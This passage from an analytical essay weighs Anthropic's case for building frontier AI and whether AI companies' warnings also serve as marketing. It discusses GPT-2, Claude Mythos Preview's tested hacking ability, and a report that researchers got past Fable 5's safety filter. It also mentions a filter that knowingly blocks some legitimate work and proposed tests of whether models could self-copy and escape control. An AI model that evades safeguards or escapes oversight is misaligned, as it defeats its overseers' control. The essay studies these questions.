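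This is real research, and some of it would have been hard to do on small models, but it is less clear that the researchers had to found a company to do it. The safety technique that has spread furthest is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Researchers including Amodei published it in 2017, four years before Anthropic existed, after testing it on Atari games and simulated robots. Karnofsky cites RLHF as a safety measure that became cheap enough for everyone to adopt, though he concedes that people dispute whether it made AI safer or only more useful to customers.

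RLHF also illustrates how safety research can speed up AI, since researchers who always need stronger models to test will always have a safety reason to build them. According to critics who draw on the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei wanted to try the technique on a language model that could discuss human values. GPT-1 was too limited, so he and his colleagues trained larger models.

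The research argument also does not justify everything Anthropic now does. In 2023 the company objected to confining safety research to systems "far behind the frontier", but a company only six months behind the leader could do nearly all the same experiments. Although it would discover new dangers six months late, which could matter a great deal if progress were very fast, it would not need to compete to have the best model on the market.

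### The race to the top

Safety work at one company could spread to others in two ways. Karnofsky is most enthusiastic about making safety measures practical. Staff take an idea that might reduce risk, test it on real products, and fix the many ways it fails until a rival can adopt it without becoming less competitive. He compares this to solar power, where heavy spending on research eventually produced something that could compete with coal.

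The other route is recruitment. If talented researchers prefer a responsible employer, its rivals have to become more responsible to hire them. Karnofsky thinks this preference also helps explain how Anthropic can do its safety work without falling behind. Many of its best people joined to do that work, and their talent keeps the company competitive.

Some of Karnofsky's optimism comes from a campaign, funded by Open Philanthropy, that asked grocers and fast food chains to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs. Once a few had agreed, others quickly followed. He puts adherence to the pledges at about half, perhaps more, and considers the campaign Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. But if half the companies keep their pledges, hens get roughly half of the promised benefit, whereas half the AI companies adopting a safeguard might prevent far less than half of the danger if one careless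 company is enough to cause a catastrophe.

The best evidence for a race to the top is that practices have spread. RLHF is now standard, and even xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published a safety policy for its frontier models. Anthropic does not always have to go first. Karnofsky wants every company to publish a document on how its models should behave, and his example comes from OpenAI.

The same interview contains some of the best evidence against it. After an update, xAI's model Grok began identifying itself as Hitler. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that the press had covered this widely, that xAI was still hiring, and that he knew of no one who had resigned over it. Published policies can also mean little if companies rewrite them when they become inconvenient. Critics have accused Anthropic of doing this with its security rules and its pledge to pause.

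Wiblin also raised the possibility that the worst company decides the outcome. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon can look for the model with the weakest safeguards. If the most reckless company has the strongest system, other companies' care may not help.

Karnofsky replied that the side with most of the resources usually wins. Police officers, for example, follow rules that criminals ignore, yet most countries have a fairly good rule of law. Similarly, if well-behaved AI systems run most of the economy, they can help to detect and stop the others. He accepts that biological weapons may be an exception and that his argument requires the careless companies to be behind. That second condition is a large one, and it gives the careful companies a reason to race to stay ahead.

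The value of a race to the top also depends on how much inexpensive measures can achieve. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, is wary of any story in which the company does good at a crippling cost to its business (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). If he is right, a race to the top will mostly spread measures that cost developers little. Those measures would help a lot if moderate effort makes AI much safer, but would do almost nothing if the risk stays high until developers take far more expensive steps, as pessimists such as Yudkowsky believe. Karnofsky says he has tried hard to understand why they are confident of this and failed.

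### Standing with governments

Karnofsky sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy, because every developer would have to follow the same rules. A leading AI company may help bring about such policy. Officials want to know how a law would affect the economy and the firms in it, and they can ask a company that has seen the newest models. If its advice leads to good rules, those rules also bind companies that would never have adopted them voluntarily. Nonprofits look more neutral, and Karnofsky thinks it is useful for officials to hear from both.

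Anthropic has had access to policymakers. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Constitutional AI lets a company go before Congress and state the principles on which it trained its model. But in another 2026 essay, he writes that it was hard to persuade most policymakers and companies of anything except a hands-off approach, because the AI of the time looked no more important than the latest consumer app.

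In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that by 2025 and 2026 opportunity, rather than risk, was driving many political decisions. He blames some of the backlash on sensational warnings that other people made in 2023 and 2024. He may be right, but it still means that politicians lost interest in the danger during the years when Anthropic became much more important.

Karnofsky says he constantly tells people that the situation terrifies him, and that it "doesn't seem to have much effect". One reason may be that some people, like Sacks, suspect the company's motives. Anthropic's lobbying on particular laws is a better test of this mechanism than its access is, but judging by its founders' and employees' own accounts, the mechanism has been the least successful of the four so far.

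### Holding a place

If only a few companies lead when AI becomes capable of doing great harm, each will have to decide whether to release a model, whether to stop training one, and whether to use its best systems for safety research or for building their successors. The rest of the world will hardly be able to influence these decisions in time. If a careful company is among the leaders, it will make these decisions in place of a careless one.

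Karnofsky was once unsure that anyone could compete at the frontier and still put safety first. He expected Anthropic to become either irrelevant or just like its rivals. By July 2025 he thought it had avoided both, and noted that many people considered its models the best in the world. This is good evidence that a company with an expensive safety programme can reach the frontier, but not yet evidence of what such a company would do at the critical moment, when this mechanism would produce nearly all its benefit.

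The word "place" also suggests a fixed number of places, but Anthropic's arrival did not remove OpenAI or Google. OpenAI lost some of its researchers and carried on, leaving two companies where there had been one. If Anthropic has kept a careless company out of the leading group, it did so by taking customers, staff and investment that the other company would have needed. Nobody can name such a company, but we would not expect to be able to even if Anthropic had kept one out.

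### When someone else really would build it

The replaceability argument is strongest when money, computer chips and staff are scarce and a rival would quickly take whatever a departing company gave up. It is much weaker when the company brought those resources into the field.

Suppose a new AI company spends $10 billion a year. If its investors would otherwise have given $8 billion of that to its rivals, the company has replaced $8 billion of AI development and added $2 billion. If they would otherwise have bought office buildings, it has added all $10 billion. Similarly, an engineer who would otherwise have worked at OpenAI adds little to the total by joining Anthropic, but one who would have stayed at a university if there were no safety-minded company to join adds a good deal. A company can also speed up its rivals by publishing a discovery or releasing a product that they feel they have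 to match.

Karnofsky considers what would happen if everyone who shares his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies. He expects that AI development would slow slightly because fewer talented people would work on it, but that the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He says those companies would be delighted if Anthropic left, because their chances of winning would improve and recruiting would become easier. He would welcome the slower pace but thinks the world would be worse off overall, because what safety-minded people do for safety outweighs the small amount they speed up AI development.

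Critics often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If they are right, a company that races is part of the problem. Karnofsky rejects the description because many of the people involved do not want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risk, and he suspects others would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of owning the most successful business in history.

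A subtler version of the objection relies on some philosophers' view that a person should follow the policy she would want everyone who reasons as she does to follow. Anthropic would like everyone to stop building AI, so on this view it should stop. Carlsmith replies that some developers have said they will continue whatever others do, so their choices do not depend on reasoning like Anthropic's and would not change if Anthropic reasoned differently.

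Both replies depend on what rival leaders think. Wiblin suggested that some are more worried than they admit and would gladly slow down if they could keep their relative position. Karnofsky said he would have "egg on my face" if that were true, and that it would surprise him in the case of Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or developers in China. Wang's later warning, from inside Zuckerberg's company, is some reason to be less sure that these rivals can't be persuaded, though it was not an offer to slow down.

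### The charge that Anthropic sped up the race

Critics who call the founders moderate accelerationists begin with GPT-3. They say Amodei pressed OpenAI to train it on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once, when academic researchers felt lucky to have ten. Some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually, but he reasoned that OpenAI should build a large lead and then take its time before releasing anything. He and his colleagues also published the scaling laws, from which every other laboratory could learn what to try.

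The critics argue that nobody else was about to do this. Google had invented the transformer, the design GPT-3 uses, but the head of its research division could not persuade executives to combine their computing power and train one giant model. The executives changed their minds only after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Chinese companies and investors also began spending heavily only after ChatGPT's release. If this history is right, the replaceability argument was weak when the founders used it and became stronger partly because they acted on it.

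Karnofsky partly agrees. He says that if everyone worried about AI had left the field ten years earlier, progress would have slowed more than if they left today, though still only moderately. He thinks others were close to noticing the same things. He also argues that a delay would have been worth less then, because safety researchers, with no powerful models to study, would not have done much with the time. This last point is reasonable, but it is in some tension with the usual complaint that safety research has had too little time. Governments could also have used those years.

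I find the critics more convincing about GPT-3 than about Anthropic's founding. Anthropic released its first public model after ChatGPT had set off a rush of investment, and by then the money and talent would probably have gone to other developers without it. One can think that the founders were wrong in 2019 and also that leaving the field would achieve little in 2026. But the GPT-3 episode counts against their judgement, since they have now reached the same convenient conclusion twice.

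The best evidence of Anthropic's restraint also comes from this period. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. In 2023 Anthropic added that it had wanted to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and said it had begun deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

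OpenAI released ChatGPT during the delay and became the best-known AI company. The decision to wait cost Anthropic a great deal, and a company interested only in profit would probably not have made it. That makes it a costly signal of sincerity, though slightly weaker than it now appears, because nobody in the summer of 2022 knew how popular a chatbot would be. The episode also lends some support to the replaceability argument, because the public had a comparable product within months even though Anthropic held back.

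Waiting for others to catch up is a modest restraint, because it lets the least patient company set the pace. Anthropic later gave up even that restraint and, starting with Claude 3 Opus, released models it described as being at the frontier. Critics say its leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier at all.

Carlsmith finds at least some evidence that investors got that impression. He says that if Anthropic broke a promise, that is a reason to expect less of its other commitments. He thinks the delayed release shows that the reluctance was genuine, and that benefiting from genuine reluctance that later gives way is different from breaking a promise. The distinction is fair, but it is not much comfort to someone who joined or invested because of the reluctance. It also suggests asking how much commercial pressure any present policy could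 withstand.

### Why Carlsmith and Karnofsky work there

Carlsmith's defence of Anthropic includes much that the company's critics could use. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more. He thinks no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He describes the best available plan as getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. He says nobody in a wiser and better coordinated world would allow any of these companies to continue. He thinks the benefits of advanced AI do not justify the risk, and that the only good reason to try to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway.

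He works at Anthropic because he thinks it probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He acknowledges in a footnote that a weakness of this exercise is having to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be at OpenAI, some in government, and some campaigning for a halt.

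He also separates the value of the company from the value of his job. Joining a harmful organisation usually adds to the harm, but someone doing safety work there may still do good overall. This is a sensible way to choose a job, but it is a limited defence of Anthropic because it would also justify doing safety work at a company that nobody should have founded.

Carlsmith accepted shares in Anthropic. When a reader objected that someone who shapes Claude's character should not lose money by raising an alarm, Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He said the sum was too large to turn down casually, partly because he could give some of it away and partly because he wanted the freedom and security it would bring. He added that he might still give it up. His answer is unusually candid, but because he has a financial stake, his staying at the company is weaker evidence of his beliefs than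 his essay is.

Karnofsky asks for less trust in Anthropic than one might expect from an employee. He advises against relying on any single promise or governance arrangement, because circumstances change and companies come to regret their promises. He would judge a company by its whole record against those of its competitors, and says that people who cannot do this should not trust any AI company. They can still do useful safety work elsewhere.

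80,000 Hours asked him what would make him stop. He said that if a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would not want to be part of building it. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether a pause might persuade governments and rivals to act, or whether they might laugh and carry on. He declined to name a level of capability at which he would stop.

That answer is more honest than a fixed limit he might later change, but it leaves a problem Rotblat's colleagues would have recognised. The evidence about a dangerous system will probably be unclear for a long time, and meanwhile the decision depends on a guess about how other people would react. Someone who already believes rivals will never slow down will keep guessing that a pause would be useless.

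### A break-even calculation

The case for entering the race can be reduced to a small calculation with invented figures. A careful company is deciding whether to start building frontier AI. By speeding up the race, it would add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. By improving its rivals' practices, it would remove 1. If it is the leader when the most dangerous systems arrive, it would remove 8 more. If *p* is the chance that it leads at that point, then:

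change in risk = 2 − 1 − 8*p* = 1 − 8*p*

Entry makes no difference when *p* is 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%. Above that, it lowers the risk.

| Chance of leading when it matters | Added by a faster race | Removed by improving rivals | Removed by leading, on average | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 point lower |
| 12.5% | 2 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 points higher |

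If the risk is 20% without the company, the company's entry lowers it to 19% in the top row and raises it to 20.2% in the bottom row. Two founders who agree about everything except their chance of winning can therefore disagree about whether to start the company.

The threshold is sensitive to small changes in the other figures. If entry adds 3 points through a faster race instead of 2, the company needs a 25% chance of leading. If entry still adds 2 points but removes 2 by improving the company's rivals, it is worthwhile at any chance above zero.

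The figures also affect one another. A company with a 10% chance of leading might spend heavily to raise it to 25%, which would remove another 1.2 points of risk on average. But the spending would also make its rivals rush. If their rushing added more than 1.2 points of risk, the company would have made the world more dangerous while improving its own position. This is probably the strongest reason to worry about a careful company that keeps raising more money to stay ahead.

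Nobody can measure these inputs. Knowing how much Anthropic sped up the race would require seeing a world without it. Researchers can count the companies that have copied a safety practice, but they can't measure how much each copy reduced risk. The chance of leading is a little easier to estimate, because one can look at spending and compare current models, though nobody knows when the decisive period will come. Karnofsky said he did not know whether Anthropic would still be a frontier company in a few years.

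The benefit of leading is the hardest to estimate and has the largest effect. It depends on how difficult safety is and on what the company does when caution would mean losing the lead. If the company has only an even chance of staying careful, and would otherwise be no better than its rivals, the benefit falls from 8 points to 4 on average, and the company needs a 25% chance of leading to break even. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wrote shortly before joining that he wished he were more confident it would.

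## Warnings that also advertise the product

A company that wants to stay among the leaders needs customers and investors, and some warnings may help win them. When a company says its model is too good at hacking to sell freely, it is also saying that the model is extremely good at hacking. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019, Anthropic's over Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and Amodei's 2025 forecast of job losses likewise suggested that the technology was powerful.

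### How fear might sell

The advertising charge holds only if the buyers and investors a warning attracts are worth more to the company than the goodwill it loses by frightening everyone else. Serazio argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, because nothing less would justify the capital invested in them. A technology that could cause extinction would be that powerful, and someone who believes AI might end civilisation will also believe it can do routine tasks such as answering email. Serazio thinks the pitch has grown more frenzied as the industry's finances have become more precarious, since investors get their money back only if people adopt AI throughout their working and private lives.

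Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that language models produce plausible text without understanding it, so talk of extinction credits them with abilities they do not have. She thinks people who promise that AI will save the world and people who fear it will end it make the same mistake, and that both help the companies sell their products. Serazio allows that the risks may be real, but Bender's argument requires that the models lack the abilities the warnings imply. A good outside test showing that a particular model has those abilities could therefore count against her argument but not his.

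Neither argument shows that fear brings in customers. Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Other AI advertisements he mentions offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If fear were a good way to sell AI to ordinary people, advertisers would probably use it.

Anthropic used a warning about AI in a television commercial that ran during a World Cup quarter-final in July 2026. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a burning house, then what looks like surveillance footage of a crowd. A voice asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" and the film cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The closing line is "There's hope in hard questions". Altman wrote that he had thought the ad was satire.

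The commercial seems to sell trustworthiness more than power. A viewer who already worries about AI may prefer the company that looks most worried about it, even if she has no view on whose model is best. This is a separate way to profit from fear, and it suits Anthropic better than its rivals because it works only for a company that can present the others as careless.

Fear also does harm, and the company that raises the alarm does not bear all of it. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* reports that in August 2026 Altman complained that the industry had made AI look terrifying by talking about extinction and job losses while failing to explain the benefits. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* describes a criminal complaint alleging that in April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then threatened to kill everyone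 at OpenAI's headquarters. (The column's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) If a warning wins customers for one company but turns the public against all AI companies, that company could profit even though the industry as a whole loses.

Whether a warning also advertises the product probably depends on the audience. A bank's head of security may want the model that frightens her, while a frightened voter may oppose the next data centre. The advertising effect is therefore most plausible when the warning describes something a particular buyer needs.

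Timing gives the critics some support. OpenAI and Anthropic issued warnings and filed for share sales within about two weeks in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. In the same two weeks, Anthropic released its most capable public model and OpenAI proposed an international body with the power to slow development. The advertising theory predicts this clustering. But the companies release models every few months and are nearly always raising money, so almost any warning would come close to a launch or fundraising. The clustering would be better evidence if the companies issued no warnings between launches.

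Three kinds of evidence would do more to separate a warning from an advertisement:

- Outsiders test the claim. This shows whether it is true, though not why the company made it, since a true claim also makes the best advertisement.
- The company gives up revenue that it could have had. This is a costly signal, unless it has a hidden benefit.
- The claim is precise enough to fail. An advertiser has little reason to name a date and a quantity that could later embarrass it.

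### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening with a page or more of coherent text. On familiar topics it produced something reasonable about half the time, but it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use models like the one it announced to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam and fake social media posts in bulk. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Three of the announcement's seven authors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic.

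Researchers who worked on language were mostly unimpressed. Within a day, Howard (2019) recorded their complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, disagreed that it was nothing special. He argued that every layperson he had spoken to was amazed, and that the hard part in technology is often showing that something can be done.

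He was less sure about withholding the model. He estimated that another group could train a copy in a month on ten rented servers at about $5,300 each, or roughly $50,000, and perhaps twice that with trial and error. OpenAI's decision would therefore delay others by a couple of months. That delay could be useful, just as software makers benefit when someone reports a security flaw to them before publishing it. But it would not stop the people he feared most, foreign governments that could easily spend $100,000 on disinformation, and people without that kind of money could not study the model or build defences against it.

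Others thought OpenAI was right to withhold the full model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. This was its reply to the comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each.

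| Date in 2019 | Size of the version released (parameters) | Share of the full model | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | The full model could make deceptive text cheap |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | 50% | It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

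OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access. In a study by Cornell researchers, which OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. By November, readers in another survey had rated the full model's credibility 6.91 out of 10 and the half-sized model's 6.72. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full version.

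Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist or anarchist propaganda. OpenAI found people discussing how to use GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had tried it. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded in its report that releasing the model in stages and partnering with researchers had helped it anticipate malicious uses.

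OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports a longer search of forums where people discuss fraud and malware. The search found plenty of talk about misuse after GPT-2's release, but fewer experiments and no successful deployments. The talk rose and fell with media coverage, so the publicity did interest potential misusers, though apparently not enough for them to get anything working. Professional threat analysts also saw no change in the operations of state-backed groups. They thought language models might not yet be worth such groups' investment because nobody had shown that the models were much better than existing ways of producing text.

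People who doubt a new AI warning still bring up GPT-2. They usually say that OpenAI called the text generator too dangerous to release, then released it nine months later, and nothing happened. This gets the outcome about right but exaggerates the warning. OpenAI was worried that the model would make deception easier, not that it would cause a catastrophe, and it expressed doubt about its own decision from the start. Its caution may have prevented some misuse, but several groups were able to copy the model, so it is more likely that there was little misuse because GPT-2 was not good enough to be worth misusing.

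The episode is weak evidence of sincerity. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, so it gave up little revenue by waiting. The following month it created a company that could take outside investment, which made publicity valuable, and it had ended the announcement by mentioning that it was hiring. The warning was also too vague to be proved wrong. OpenAI could have said, for example, that it expected at least three documented disinformation campaigns to use a model of this size within a year of its release. An absence of misuse would then have shown that it was wrong. Without such a prediction, people could reasonably conclude either that OpenAI had been careful or that it had raised a false alarm.

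### Mythos Preview and the bomb shelter

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. Its claim was more specific than OpenAI's. Anthropic called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and testing, its first such document for a model it did not put on sale. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

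Most of the companies and organisations that did get access were large. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which describes the programme for sharing the model with defenders, lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software could also use the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The list price was $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

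By 10 April, days later, critics including David Sacks were accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture (Small, 2026). On a podcast later that month, Altman criticised the warning as marketing. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that he called it incredible marketing to announce that you have built a bomb, are about to drop it on people, and will sell them a shelter for $100 million if you pick them as customers. He also said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify it.

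Altman's comparison is partly right. The flaws were already in the software, but Anthropic built the tool that made them easy to find and then chose who could use it to protect themselves. The comparison is weaker on price, because Anthropic offered its partners $100 million of free use, whereas the man in the joke charges that much for a shelter. Still, free samples are a common way to win customers, and a company that builds its security work around Mythos will probably pay for it once the credits run out.

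Altman's position as a competitor also matters. By 15 April, *Anthropic's Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* (Albergotti, 2026) already listed OpenAI's GPT 5.4-cyber alongside Mythos as a step up in what AI could do. Altman conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate and that very dangerous models would need a different kind of release, so his disagreement with Anthropic was partly about which models were dangerous enough to need one.

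On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026) objects to the name Mythos. In ancient Greek, a *mythos* was a story that people accepted without checking, in contrast to *logos*, or reasoned argument, and the essay interprets the name as an instruction to take the company's word. The name is an odd choice for a safety company, but by the time the essay appeared in June, a government body had tested the model, so people didn't have to take Anthropic's word for everything.

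### What the outside test found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. It used two kinds of test on Mythos Preview, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

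These challenges test isolated skills, whereas a real attacker has to combine many. So AISI also built a simulated corporate network and a 32-step attack on it, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. It estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

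The model failed another simulation, called Cooling Tower, which involved industrial control systems. AISI cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this failure, because the model got stuck in the office-computer parts of the network before reaching the industrial ones.

In May AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first to complete both. Luck could account for much of the rise from 3 to 6 on the 32-step attack, because a model that succeeds exactly half the time would score 3 or lower in about 17% of sets of ten attempts and 6 or higher in about 38%. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement.

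AISI's tests contradict the claim that Mythos was only hype, but they don't confirm everything people said about it. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to a network that nobody was defending, and did not penalize it for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The power grids and hospitals mentioned in press coverage may be in either group.

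Anthropic was not very far ahead, either. AISI had estimated in February that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend. The newer Mythos still did better than GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests, but the warning was about a kind of model that several companies would soon have, which makes it more useful as a warning and somewhat less useful as an advertisement for Anthropic.

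### From restricted access to public sale

InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called the restriction an unusual move. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries and said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It said a general release would require highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed.

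A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), a safety filter passes certain requests for help with hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the filter cautiously, knowing it would also catch some legitimate work, and said it was triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable cost twice as much as the Opus models.

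The two announcements do not quite contradict each other. In the first, Anthropic described safeguards precise enough to let defenders use the hacking skills while keeping attackers out. Fable's filter is cruder and is meant to withhold those skills from everyone. But a company cannot prepare, test and launch a frontier model in seven days, so Anthropic must have known on 2 June that it was close to selling one, though that day's announcement would have given readers a different impression.

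On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to switch off both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed the restriction through national security export controls. The reported reason was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

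Sacks now used Anthropic's warnings against it. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware, he called the refusal inconsistent with the company's safety-first image and with its own lobbying to have Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks had accused the company in October 2025 of exaggerating the danger. He was not necessarily contradicting himself, since one can hold a company to its own words without believing them. Still, it is hard to see why the government would cut off a product over a security weakness if the danger were mostly marketing. His account of the refusal is also only one side's, and Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

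Anthropic made a real sacrifice by keeping its best model off general sale for nine weeks, from 7 April to 9 June, when many businesses would presumably have paid for it. But the restriction also brought publicity, relationships with some of the world's largest companies, and demand that had built up by the time Fable went on sale at a premium. A company short of computing power might also have chosen to serve an expensive model to a few customers first. This looks closer to the version of the invented contract example in which refusing has a hidden benefit. The restriction should therefore make an observer only a little more confident that Anthropic believed its warning.

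OpenAI's actions are more informative. By June, according to Axios, it was giving unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. In September it limited the cyber features of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The simpler explanation is that both companies knew their models could do damage in the wrong hands. OpenAI could also have copied Anthropic because it had noticed how well the marketing worked, but doing so was slightly embarrassing, since Altman had mocked Anthropic for restricting access and had said that OpenAI would lean towards wider release.

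### The forecast about entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. This gives critics of fear-based marketing a better example than extinction, which no customer wants. Many employers would like to spend less on wages, so the ability to replace workers is both the danger Amodei describes and what the customer is paying for.

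Suppose a firm employs 100 junior analysts at $60,000 each. If its managers believe that AI will soon do half of the analysts' work, they should be willing to pay up to $3 million a year for it. They don't need to believe anything about the end of civilisation, and they may not find the forecast frightening.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, replied in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. According to Huang, Amodei thought AI was so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Huang also had a financial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI and does best when as many companies as possible are building it. His reply was mostly about Amodei's motives and did not settle how many jobs AI will eliminate.

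Amodei's defence was that people who make a technology and foresee a harm have a duty to say so. Workers, students and governments can prepare only for changes they have heard about. But the duty to warn doesn't justify the figure of one half. A chief executive whose estimate might lead a student to abandon a degree also has a duty to explain where the estimate came from and how confident he is in it.

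The forecast is more precise than the GPT-2 warning because it names a group of jobs, a share and a period. It is still hard to score, because Amodei's "could" is consistent with any outcome and no official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs. It is also unclear whether a job that a company never advertises counts as one that AI has eliminated.

Employment evidence from August and September 2026 showed no general collapse in office work, though there were some signs of trouble for its youngest workers. The early end of Amodei's range had passed without anything close to the loss he described, but the late end is May 2030. If half the jobs disappeared at a steady pace over five years, about 13% would be gone after sixteen months. If the losses started slowly and then accelerated, as they might if companies need time to reorganise around a new technology, the figure could be 3% or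 4%, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary weak year for hiring. Amodei could make the forecast much easier to check by choosing a published employment series and saying what he expects it to show each year until 2030.

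## The 2023 extinction statement and the companies' record on regulation

In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies took their warnings to lawmakers. The companies have since had to take positions on actual bills. Those positions are the best evidence on the charge of regulatory capture, because every bill imposes costs on someone.

### The Senate hearing and the one-sentence statement

Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows that when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific reforms, Altman proposed an agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also proposed that models pass safety tests before release, such as checks on whether they could copy themselves and escape their developer's control, and that outside experts audit the results.

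Altman thought the computing power that went into a model was the easiest basis for deciding who needed a licence, but he preferred to go by what the model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted a licensing agency for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, which he said might take a long time to arrive. He did not think the models of the time needed one.

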